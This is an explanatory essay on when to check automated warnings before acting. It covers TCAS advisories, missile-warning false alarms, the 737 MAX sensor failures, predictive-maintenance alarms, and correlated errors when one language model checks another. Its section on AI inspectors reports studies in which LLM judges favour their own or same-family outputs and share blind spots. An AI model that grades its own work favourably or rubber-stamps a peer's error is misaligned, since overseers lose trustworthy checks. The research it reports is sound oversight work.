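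The law leaves pilots almost no room to check a resolution advisory (RA) before acting on it. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a European rule, requires pilots to "respond immediately by following the RA, as indicated", unless that would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The FAA's guidance gives them five seconds to respond, or two and a half if the advisory strengthens or reverses. Only a few warnings take priority over an RA, such as those for a stall or for rising ground.

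The only check crews can still make is to look out of the window, and regulators disagree about whether they may rely on it. The FAA lets a crew disregard an RA if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. It adds that pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and that they can hardly judge another aircraft's height by eye at cruising level. The European regulator, EASA, has told manufacturers that their manuals must not let crews rely on a sighting that contradicts an RA. EASA's position seems safer because the visual check is so unreliable.

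### What happened over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

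The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot objected that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller repeated the instruction, then reported the other aircraft at two o'clock, to the right, although it was approaching from the left. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, and everyone on board died.

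The controller gave the Tupolev's crew independent information, but it was wrong. The controller was working alone and moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the control centre's visual conflict warning and its telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. A controller's height data may also be older than the data TCAS uses, and controllers do not learn of an RA unless a pilot reports it.

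German investigators concluded that clarifying a resolution advisory with the controller or with other instruments would defeat the purpose of TCAS, because too little time might remain to get out of the way. They also found that both crews had followed their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while DHL's manual followed the FAA's guidance. The accident therefore supports acting quickly, but also agreeing beforehand on which source takes priority when people may have to act without checking. Everyone involved needs the same rule.

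A pilot who stops to check a collision warning also puts the other aircraft at risk. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that when one crew does not respond, the other aircraft's system has fewer ways to avoid the collision. That system then protects its aircraft less well than if the unresponsive aircraft had no ACAS. The cost model leaves out this risk because it counts only the operator's own losses.

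Acting on a warning at once can also cause problems. In the first week of March 2025, TCAS issued ten false resolution advisories near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and three aircraft broke off their landings, according to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025). The FAA traced the false advisories to anti-drone equipment operated nearby by the Secret Service. Senator Ted Cruz said that the equipment used a frequency similar to TCAS's and that the FAA had warned against the test (Funk, 2025, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*). The pilots could not have known any of this in five seconds. Ten unnecessary manoeuvres in crowded airspace carry some risk, but far less than a habit of doubting the system.

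Many pilots do not follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe to study how crews responded to RAs. Eight seconds after a first RA, 38% of crews were flying it correctly and 34% were moving in the opposite direction. When the RA lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% were flying it correctly at 12 seconds and 18% were going the wrong way. Radar reports arrive up to three seconds late and estimate height imperfectly, so some pilots may have done better. Drozdowski and Michalski could not tell whether the wrong responses had made flying less safe. Pilots also get little practice outside the simulator, because RAs occur only about once per 6,600 flight hours.

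### Automating the response

One way to avoid slow or wrong responses is to automate the response. Some autopilots can already fly a resolution advisory, and Airbus recommends its own version to help crews follow advisories correctly.

Manzey and colleagues would go further and automate the response wherever no check is possible and the PPV is above 50%. But 50% is the right threshold only if a needless action costs as much as a missed event. Without a check, acting is best when the PPV is above F / (F + M), which is 9% in the running example. A company that automated only above 50% would leave the warnings between 9% and 50% to people, who tend to ignore many of them. If a needless action cost 100 and a missed event cost 10, as could be the case when shutting down a factory over a minor fault, the threshold would be 91%. At a PPV of 60%, automatic shutdowns would then lose an average of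 40 per warning, compared with 6 for ignoring every warning.

Manzey and colleagues would require a response to every alarm where misses are far worse than false alarms, but they make no matching exception for needless actions that are very expensive. An employer who wants to automate a response should therefore consider the harm from a miss and the expense of a needless action before looking at the PPV. Automation is also easier to justify for a provisional action, which a person can reverse after a check.

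### Waiting for more signals

An operator can also wait to see whether more warnings follow. Suppose an intrusion warning has a 2% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 49, and each further warning is ten times as probable if there is an intruder as if there is not. Each further warning then multiplies the odds by ten, its likelihood ratio. After a second warning the odds are 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. After a third they are 100 to 49, or 67%, and at the costs in the running example the operator could act without a check.

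Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, calculated the best waiting time before acting on a signal. They found that the exact answer would be hard to apply in many workplaces, so they also derived a simpler, short-sighted rule. In their simulations, this rule behaved much like the exact one and did better than common policies, such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

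Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler treated the problem as choosing a single moment to act. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender keeps updating the probability that an intrusion has begun, using all the alerts and login attempts so far. They proved that an optimal policy is to wait until that probability passes a threshold and then act. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the method to several defensive actions in a row. Calculating the exact thresholds is impractical for most real networks, so a program learns them by trial and error in a simulation.

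Waiting needs no inspector, but the likelihood ratios multiply like this only if the signals are independent. If a nightly backup program triggers the detector because it reads thousands of files, it will trigger it again the next night, and ten such signals will be no stronger evidence than one. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time. Someone who copies a customer database in an hour and leaves may never set off a second signal.

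### More warnings than inspectors

The model so far applies only when somebody is free to do the check. If each of the 102 daily warnings at Axelsson's site took half an hour to investigate, the site would need 51 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time inspectors for a couple of dozen users.

Long delays begin well before the work exceeds the staff's capacity. Suppose one inspector can check an average of 20 warnings in an eight-hour day, and that warnings arrive at random and vary in how long they take. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time from a warning's arrival to the end of its check, in working days, as

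1 / (20 − warnings per day)

With ten warnings a day, the delay is 48 minutes. With 18 it is four hours, and with 19 it is a full working day. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. An attacker can deliberately cause this by flooding the inspectors with warnings.

A queue of warnings raises D, because a real event goes on doing harm while its warning waits. If D rises from 5 to 20 in the running example, the chance of a real event above which the operator should act without checking falls from 60% to 30%. The queue also raises K, the true cost of a check, because time spent on one warning is unavailable for the others. If K rises from 1 to 4 and D is still 5, checking is best only when the chance of a real event is between 4% and 40%. The busy students in the fourth plant experiment likewise checked fewer of their alarms.

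Inspectors waste much of their time if they check warnings in order of arrival, and they can also waste it by starting with the most likely ones. At the original costs, checking a warning with a p of 10% saves 7.5 compared with acting on it at once, while checking one with a p of 50% saves 1.5. The inspector should therefore check the 10% warning first. If nobody will be free to check the 50% warning soon, the operator should act on it without a check.

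## What makes an inspection independent

A check's error rate often depends on what caused the warning, although the cost calculations so far assumed that it was fixed. If a broken thermometer makes an AI system warn that a pump is overheating, a technician who reads the same thermometer will confirm the warning every time, even if they are normally good at spotting overheated pumps.

An inspection is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the warning's errors. The pump check is not independent because it uses the same sensor as the warning. Even with two sensors, a fault in the computer that carries both sets of readings can corrupt both. A warning and its check may also share errors because they come from the same AI model, or from two models trained on largely the same text.

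Shared assumptions are harder to notice. For example, if two intrusion detectors learned from the same research group's labels, the second would probably confirm most of the first one's alarms, even those another group would call false. Human inspectors can lose their independence too, because someone who knows what the AI concluded may look for reasons to agree.

ByteDance's stress tests are fairly independent because they put the processor under heavy load and check whether it fails, rather than re-examining the measurements behind Falcon's warning.

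### The arithmetic of a shared cause

In its odds form, Bayes' rule works for an inspection as it does for a further warning:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

When an inspection confirms a warning, the likelihood ratio is the share of real events it confirms divided by the share of false alarms it confirms. If it confirms 90% of real events and 5% of false alarms, the ratio is 18. At a PPV of 10%, a confirmation raises the odds that the event is real from 1:9 to 18:9, or 2:1, which is a probability of 67%.

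Now suppose that half of the false alarms have a cause that also fools the inspection. It confirms all of those, and 5% of the rest, so the share of false alarms it confirms is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.525, or about 1.7, and a confirmed warning has only a 16% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 are true, and the inspection confirms 90 of them in either case. But it now also confirms about 472 false alarms, instead of 45.

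| False alarms whose cause also fools the inspection | Chance the warning is true if the inspection confirms it | Chance it is true if the inspection clears it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 51% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 26% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 2.3% |

A good inspection confirms so few false alarms on its own that an overlap of just 5% nearly doubles the number. The chance that an event is real after a clean result barely changes, because this kind of overlap adds wrong confirmations without changing how many real events are wrongly cleared.

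With the costs in the running example, an operator should act immediately on a warning that has a 67% chance of being true, but should check again if the chance is 16%. An operator who doesn't know about the overlap will therefore stop checking too early.

### Why missile warning uses two kinds of sensor

In October 1960, an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A second radar of the same design, pointing the same way, could have produced the same false alarm, but a sensor that detects the heat of a rocket motor would not have.

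The United States began operating infrared satellites in 1971, mainly to detect attacks earlier and from more directions. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*, satellites could raise the warning time for a long-range missile from about 15 minutes to as much as 27. They could also spot weapons approaching from directions the radars did not cover. The cross-check they provided against false alarms was an added benefit. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate on a series of false alarms, later described the combination of infrared and radar as a fundamental feature of the system. The military calls it "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors detect different physical phenomena.

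Radars and satellites have both given false warnings, but from different causes. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that he had been far from certain, but that an attack with only five missiles made little sense and ground radar had not confirmed it. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected off high clouds.

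However, if radar detects nothing in the first minutes after a reported launch, that is weak evidence against the warning. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, and Hart and Goldwater expected the American radars to detect long-range missiles several minutes after the satellites did. An independent source can contradict a warning only once it could have detected the event.

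On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass missile attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a phone call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200, as his colleague Robert Gates later recounted. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got from a computer test into the live display.

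In a memo to Carter included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had recognised the error. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at other command posts noticed contradictions within a minute, and an emergency conference ruled the warning false in under six. By then the military had launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

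The next serious false alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose screens showed nothing. As a precaution, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

The suspected cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route. The false missiles came back three days later, when NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault.

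*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the boards showing the warning also displayed sensor readings, which showed nothing. The numbers in the warning also changed without any pattern and differed between command posts.

An independent inspection needs its own path for the data as well as its own sensor. Neither the November 1979 nor the June 1980 alarm began in a sensor, and if all the data had passed through NORAD's computers, having two kinds of sensor might not have helped. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data straight to all four main command posts, so a fault at NORAD could not corrupt every copy. The other radars, including those that watched for land-based missiles, reported only through NORAD.

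Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's. NORAD also removed the spaces for missile numbers from its test messages.

Brown and the two senators took the episodes as evidence that the safeguards worked. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, in the National Security Archive's summary, that a Soviet missile test or a political crisis at the same moment could have led to a much more dangerous response. Such a coincidence was possible, because in 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every five days. Independent sources can still mislead people at the same time by chance, but sources that share a cause of error do so far more often.

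The United States still relies on this method. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different sources must confirm an incoming missile before the US military launches a retaliatory strike. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found that a 2011 military instruction measures warning coverage by whether both infrared and radar can detect a launch. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, which leave little time to check, the instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed.

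The same instruction gives infrared coverage of an area the top rating only if two satellites can see all of it from different angles. The different angles make the satellites partly independent, because sunlight that interferes with one may miss the other, while both would detect a large fire.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose seemed too high. Like TCAS, it was conventional software rather than AI. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

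Two of these aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in 2019, killing 346 people. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer recover. MCAS relied on the same bad sensor for each dive, so the repetition added no evidence that the nose was too high.

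MCAS also acted on its own, so the crew had to work out the problem while fighting the controls. In a missile command post, by contrast, people had to act on the false display before anything irreversible could happen.

The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Comparing two sensors shows when one has failed, but not which one. A program can then stop acting, but that is a good response only where doing nothing is fairly safe. Two sensors of the same type also share weaknesses. Ice, for example, could jam both in the same position, making them agree on a false reading. A gyroscope would not have that weakness, because it measures the aircraft's tilt without touching the air.

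### A second AI model as the inspector

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a second AI model may wrongly confirm a false warning from the first. Asking a second model is still tempting because it costs very little and takes seconds.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

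Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer therefore cannot judge independence from the suppliers' names.

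Some wrong options attract almost everyone, so agreement on errors does not prove that two models have a common origin. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this by comparing each pair with what other models do on the same questions. It also measures common-mode failure, in which two models give the same wrong answer. On hard science questions, the rate ranged from about 2% to 47% across four example pairs, so some pairs evidently make far better cross-checks than others.

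An attractive wrong answer can fool both models, so it is a problem for an operator whatever its origin. A vote among many models does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but it was not always the majority answer.

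Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation c and they are all equally good, the average of n forecasts is worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

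independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more such models would never raise the figure above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Kim and colleagues also tested how one model grades another. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked down right answers that it had missed. A weaker model that checks a stronger one may therefore dismiss some true warnings because it cannot detect the problem.

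Models may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favoured other models from their own family by about as much. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see the models' names than when the names were hidden. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI also found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work.

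Other researchers doubt that all of this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may accept its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To test for favouritism, researchers have to compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally bad answers from a model of similar ability.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so there was no familiar style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding the source of a warning from a second model is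 therefore a sensible precaution, though the medical results suggest that it won't remove all of the bias.

Either favouritism or a shared blind spot can make the second model confirm a false alarm. None of these experiments measured how often that happens with warnings about machines, networks or patients, and the percentages from exam questions will not apply to such warnings.

A second model is more useful if it gathers new evidence instead of rereading the log entry that set off the warning. It might search another machine's records or write a reproducer, which is an input that triggers a reported software flaw. The result of running the reproducer depends on what the software does, although the model could still misread it.

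### Explanations and the inspector's own view

Many AI systems explain their warnings, for example by listing the readings that raised the score. This can save an inspector a lot of time. If a warning about a suspicious directory search names the account and the computer, an analyst knows which logs to open.

An AI's explanation of its warning comes from the same model and data as the warning, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. If the AI writes equally convincing explanations for false alarms and true warnings, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a warning with a 10% chance of being true stays at 10%. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

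The inspector gets new evidence by following up on the AI's explanation. Suppose the AI says that an account logged in from a country where its owner has never been. Rereading the login record shows only that the AI read it correctly. Calling the owner to ask whether they are travelling adds new evidence. An explanation can also help an operator dismiss a warning. For example, if it cites files that were read overnight, the operator can check the backup schedule and find that the nightly backup was running at the time.

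Inspectors can check a warning independently only if they can reach the underlying data. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an imaginary missile-warning officer whose new machine learning tools have made the raw sensor data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, and no way to tell whether the software has made a mistake. Missile-warning officers in 1980 could at least look at the sensor readings.

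Knowing the AI's conclusion can also weaken an inspection that uses good data. Suppose an inspector simply agrees with the warning in three cases out of ten and judges the rest properly, with the error rates used earlier. The inspector confirms 93% of real events but also 33.5% of false alarms. A confirmed warning has a 24% chance of being true, compared with 67% if the inspector had judged every case properly.

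An organisation may ask inspectors to record their own view before they see the AI's. This precaution also matters for radiologists, who may otherwise see the AI's reading before they have studied the scan. Inspectors can change their view later, but if the organisation keeps both the first view and the revised one, it can see how often people change their minds and whether they were right to.

An inspector without the AI's hints may take longer or miss something small. One compromise is to tell the inspector which machine or which part of a scan to examine but withhold the score and the suspected fault. Inspectors will still guess that they were sent because of a warning. Mixing in some cases without warnings would make that guess less reliable, but it would require extra inspections.

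It may also help to have one person judge a warning and another respond to it. Hart and Goldwater recommended this for missile attacks, because each job involves different considerations under extreme pressure. They found no one who disagreed, but they also found little formal study of the question.

### Using a check that is only partly independent

Few workplaces have the resources for a completely independent inspection of every warning, but a partly dependent inspection can still be worth doing if the operator knows how much it overlaps with the AI.

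With the costs in the running example and a PPV of 10%, ignoring a warning costs 10 on average and acting at once costs 9. The independent inspection described earlier costs 2.9, including its mistakes. If the inspection also wrongly confirms half of the false alarms, its cost rises to about 7.2, which is still lower than the cost of acting at once or ignoring the warning. Acting at once becomes cheaper only when that share passes about 71%. Most of the remaining benefit comes from the false alarms that the inspection still clears.

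An organisation can measure the overlap by running the inspection on past warnings it knows were false. Testing it on ordinary harmless cases would not work, because they do not contain whatever caused the AI's false alarms. An inspection that wrongly confirms 5% of ordinary cases might wrongly confirm half of those false alarms. For AI graders, Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the errors of each pair of models against known answers.

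A fairly small test can expose a large overlap. Out of 60 known false alarms, the independent inspection would confirm about three, while the one with a 50% overlap would confirm about 31. An inspection with a 5% overlap would confirm about six, which is hard to tell from three. Even that small overlap lowers the chance that a confirmed warning is true from 67% to 51%. The organisation has to repeat the test after an update to the AI, since the new version may make different mistakes.

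If the test reveals the shared cause, the operator can choose a second check that this cause cannot affect. A technician who suspects the thermometer can hold another one against the pump. In the example with a 50% overlap, a confirmed warning has a 16% probability of being correct. A second check that also confirmed the fault would raise this to 77%, provided it had the same basic error rates and was independent of both the warning and the first inspection.

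## Checking predicted machine faults and reading a clean result

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when its data suggest that it will soon fail, instead of waiting for a breakdown or following a fixed schedule. The data are usually measurements of vibration, temperature, pressure or metal in the oil. Some programs turn these data into an anomaly score, which measures how far a machine's readings are from those of a healthy one. Others estimate how long the machine will last and warn when too little time remains. For example, the model in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* warns when its estimate for a jet engine falls to 30 cycles, or about 30 flights.

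In *A Time-Frequency Analysis Based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal*, Leoni, Palman and Tanelli describe the steps for AW169 helicopters. Each helicopter has 23 vibration sensors that monitor 88 parts of the transmission, which carries the engines' power to the rotor. The sensors produce more data than the onboard computer can store, so about every 15 minutes it condenses the latest signals into a few numbers called health indexes and then overwrites the signals. Ground staff download the indexes after the flight. In the traditional method, an alarm goes off when any index passes a threshold that engineers set by hand.

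Newer systems learn how several readings normally change together. An airliner's bleed air system, for example, takes hot compressed air from the engines and supplies it to the cabin and other systems. A model trained on healthy flights can predict the air pressure after take-off from engine speed and valve positions. If the measured pressure drifts from the prediction, a valve or a sensor may be failing.

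### The time available for a check

Damage usually becomes detectable some time before a part fails. Engineers call the time in between the P-F interval, for "potential failure" and "functional failure". The warning, inspection and repair all have to fit into it. Its length depends on both the part and the detection method. A worn bearing may vibrate unusually for weeks but run hot only in its last hours, so a vibration warning leaves more time than a temperature warning. An inspection can also come too early, when the damage already affects the vibration but is still too small to see.

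The airline maintenance company AFI KLM E&M aims to give warning an average of 30 to 50 flights before a fault, according to its *Prognos® for Aircraft*. At five flights a day, that is six to ten days, which may be enough time to arrange an inspection during an overnight stop. Maintenance managers quoted by NBAA, the US business aviation association, describe scheduling repairs this way. Until someone resolves the warning, the operator can limit how the aircraft flies or monitor it more closely.

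Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, allow more time. They collected data from 71,451 airline flights, covering nine combinations of aircraft type and confirmed bleed air fault, and labelled the last 100 flights before each fault as the period in which a model should warn. They chose 100 because symptoms grow stronger as a fault approaches and because an airline needs time to plan. But damage does not always begin that early, so some of those flights may contain no symptom. They also left out the flights from 500 to 100 before each fault to separate healthy aircraft from failing ones more clearly, although a system in daily use has to judge those flights too.

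### False warnings in service

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework* tested its model on simulated engines. Results from machines in normal use are harder to find because most airlines keep their data private. One of the few recent measurements comes from *Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* (2025), in which researchers at Inha University and Korea Aerospace Industries compared gearbox alarms on working helicopters with maintenance records. They counted an alarm as true if technicians replaced the part and the alarm then stopped.

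With the original thresholds, 20.2% of flights outside the fault periods had at least one alarm. Many alarms came from brief spikes in the data, which are usually unrelated to damage, or from ordinary changes in how the helicopter was flying. The researchers removed the spikes before recalculating the thresholds and raised the thresholds for flights with unusual combinations of speed, temperature and other conditions. The share of normal flights with an alarm fell to 3.0%, and the system still detected real faults at about the same time as before.

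Even a 3% false alarm rate is high when faults are rare. If one flight in 1,000 has a real fault and the system detects every fault, only about 3% of the flights with alarms have one. Raising the alarm threshold during unusual flying could also hide a fault that appears only under heavy load. The researchers had few confirmed faults to test this with, all from one operator and one type of helicopter.

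*Aura* (2026) reports a better result from Boeing 777s and Airbus A320s at China Southern Airlines. Over about two months and 13,000 flights, the system raised no false alarms. It gave one critical warning, on 31 December 2025, and maintenance records confirmed the fault. Boeing has estimated that one such detection saves an airline about $50,000.

One true warning is too few to establish a positive predictive value (PPV). If the real false alarm rate were one in 5,000 flights, the chance of seeing none in 13,000 would still be 7%. At that rate, an airline would get two or three false alarms for each true warning, if real faults stayed as rare as they were in those two months. A system that warns so seldom may also miss faults. Lin and colleagues tested more than 25 models on their airline data, and even the strongest did poorly on subtle faults.

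Missed faults are especially hard to count because nobody opens a gearbox that seems healthy. *Health Monitoring Survey of Bell 412EP Transmissions* (2016) compared 12 helicopters with confirmed faults to eight with no known faults. But the vibration indicators being tested had originally detected those 12 faults, so the sample probably makes missed faults look rarer than they are.

Some warnings prevent failures. *Improving the Performance of Bearing Fault Detection* describes a helicopter whose vibration data revealed a damaged engine bearing. The operator grounded the helicopter and repaired the bearing before the engine could fail.

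### From the logbook to the spanner

Technicians usually begin with cheap checks that cannot harm the machine. Skipping these checks on an aircraft engine can be very expensive. According to *Anomaly Detection Based on Aggregation of Indicators* (2014), a person has to confirm each possible anomaly because a false alarm can lead to the needless removal of an engine.

An inspector may be able to explain a warning within minutes by checking the operating log. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) lists several patterns in wind turbine data that look abnormal but aren't faults. When a turbine produces no power in a good wind, the reason is often that its operator scheduled a stop. In very strong wind, the control system turns the blades to reduce the load on them. Operators could prevent much of this confusion by labelling planned stops and power limits in the data.

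The next step is to find out whether the sensor works. A technician can look for a loose cable, compare the reading with one from a handheld instrument, or check whether the reading makes physical sense given the other sensors' readings. Software can also do this last check, but not very well yet. In an experiment in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026), a program predicted the reading of each of 14 sensors on simulated jet engines from the other 13 readings and four operating conditions. It detected only about 29% to 45% of the faulty readings, but when it raised an alarm, it identified the right sensor at least 85% of the time.

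The researchers set the program to flag about 5% of healthy readings. At those rates, a clean result reduces the odds of a sensor fault by only about a third. The researchers also assumed that the values for the four operating conditions were always correct. In a real engine, those values come from sensors too, and someone who wants to mislead the operator could falsify them.

If the sensor seems fine, an expert can look at the raw signal behind the score. A single sharp spike suggests a glitch, while a pattern that repeats with each turn of a gear suggests a damaged tooth. But on the AW169, the computer may have overwritten the signal that caused the alarm. Leoni and colleagues had raw signals for only 9% of the index records from one helicopter and 23% from another. They automated the expert's check by comparing each surviving signal with healthy ones, which removed all the false alarms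 in their data. Each helicopter had only one known fault, so they could not measure how often the method would dismiss a true alarm.

Comparison with a sister machine helps rule out causes that affect both, such as hot weather or poor fuel. The Korean helicopters had matching gears on the left and right of the gearbox. In one case, only the left intermediate gear exceeded its threshold, and the maintenance record showed that this gear was misaligned. The comparison can fail if both machines are the same age and equally worn. Technicians can also swap a suspect unit with its twin and see whether the warning moves with the suspect unit. If the warning stays where it was, the cause is probably in the wiring or the sensor. On an aircraft, a swap may put a faulty unit on a healthy engine.

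All these checks use measurements from a running machine. An inspector can use a different physical method to look for the damage itself, but each method misses different kinds of damage.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borescope (a camera on a thin probe) | Surface cracks, burns, missing pieces | Damage below the surface or out of view | The probe can scratch a part or leave a piece behind |
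| Oil analysis | Metal from worn gears and bearings | Cracks that shed no metal, electrical faults | Almost nothing |
| Ultrasound | Cracks inside solid metal | Cracks at an awkward angle, loose connections | Little, unless technicians have to remove other parts to reach the metal |
| Dismantling | Damage that no probe can reach | Faults that appear only when the machine is running | Seals, connectors and anything that someone refits wrongly |

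Visual inspection identifies only around 25% of wiring problems in US weapon systems, according to NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment*. If a technician looks over a cable and sees nothing wrong, the chance of a wiring fault has barely changed.

Dismantling comes last because it costs the most and can destroy evidence. For example, unplugging a connector and plugging it back in may clean a dirty contact, so the fault disappears for a while and nobody learns what caused it.

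### No fault found

Airlines and air forces often remove a suspect part and send it to a workshop. If the workshop can't find anything wrong, it records "no fault found", or NFF. *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014), a review of the research, reports that most avionics engineers put the NFF rate for any given piece of equipment at 30% to 50%. If a fleet sent 100 units of one type for repair each year at £10,000 each, a 50% rate would waste £500,000 a year.

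An April 2019 US Department of Defense memo gave a similar figure. Field Service USA's *Lockheed Martin's Solution for Intermittent Fault Detection* quotes it as saying that an NFF rate of up to 50% was not uncommon for electronic components entering maintenance. The memo put the annual cost at about $3 billion. These rates are for electronics, and most of the parts were removed after a pilot's report or a conventional self-test, so they don't measure how often AI warnings are false.

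AFI KLM E&M claims that workshops confirmed a fault in every one of the hundreds of parts it removed because of its predictions. If that is true, its warnings are far better than the usual grounds for removing a part, but the claim comes from the company's own marketing. An aviation manager quoted in Air International (2023) thought predictive maintenance might raise no-fault-found (NFF) rates, because airlines would remove parts earlier. A part with slight wear may still pass the workshop's test.

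A high NFF rate doesn't prove that the warnings were false. Khan and colleagues describe hurried technicians who replace three units at once because finding the faulty one would take longer. The aircraft works again, but two of the three units will test clean. If technicians always replaced two units to cure one real fault, the NFF rate would be 50% even if every warning were true.

For *A research study of no fault found (NFF)*, Hockley and Lacey (2017) interviewed more than 70 maintenance staff from seven Royal Air Force aircraft fleets. Staff sometimes replaced whichever part was in stock instead of the part they suspected. The supply system then ordered more of the parts they kept replacing, while the part they needed remained unavailable. Some junior technicians could not look up an aircraft's fault history, so they were likely to repeat a repair that had already failed.

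The right part can also pass its test while still faulty. Many electronic faults are intermittent. A cracked solder joint may lose contact for a moment when it vibrates and then work perfectly on a still workbench. Cold, heat and altitude can have similar effects, and the maintenance staff told Hockley and Lacey that tests on the ground rarely reproduce them. The air force found some hidden faults by testing parts in a chamber that imitates flight conditions, but no bench test can reproduce the forces of a tight turn.

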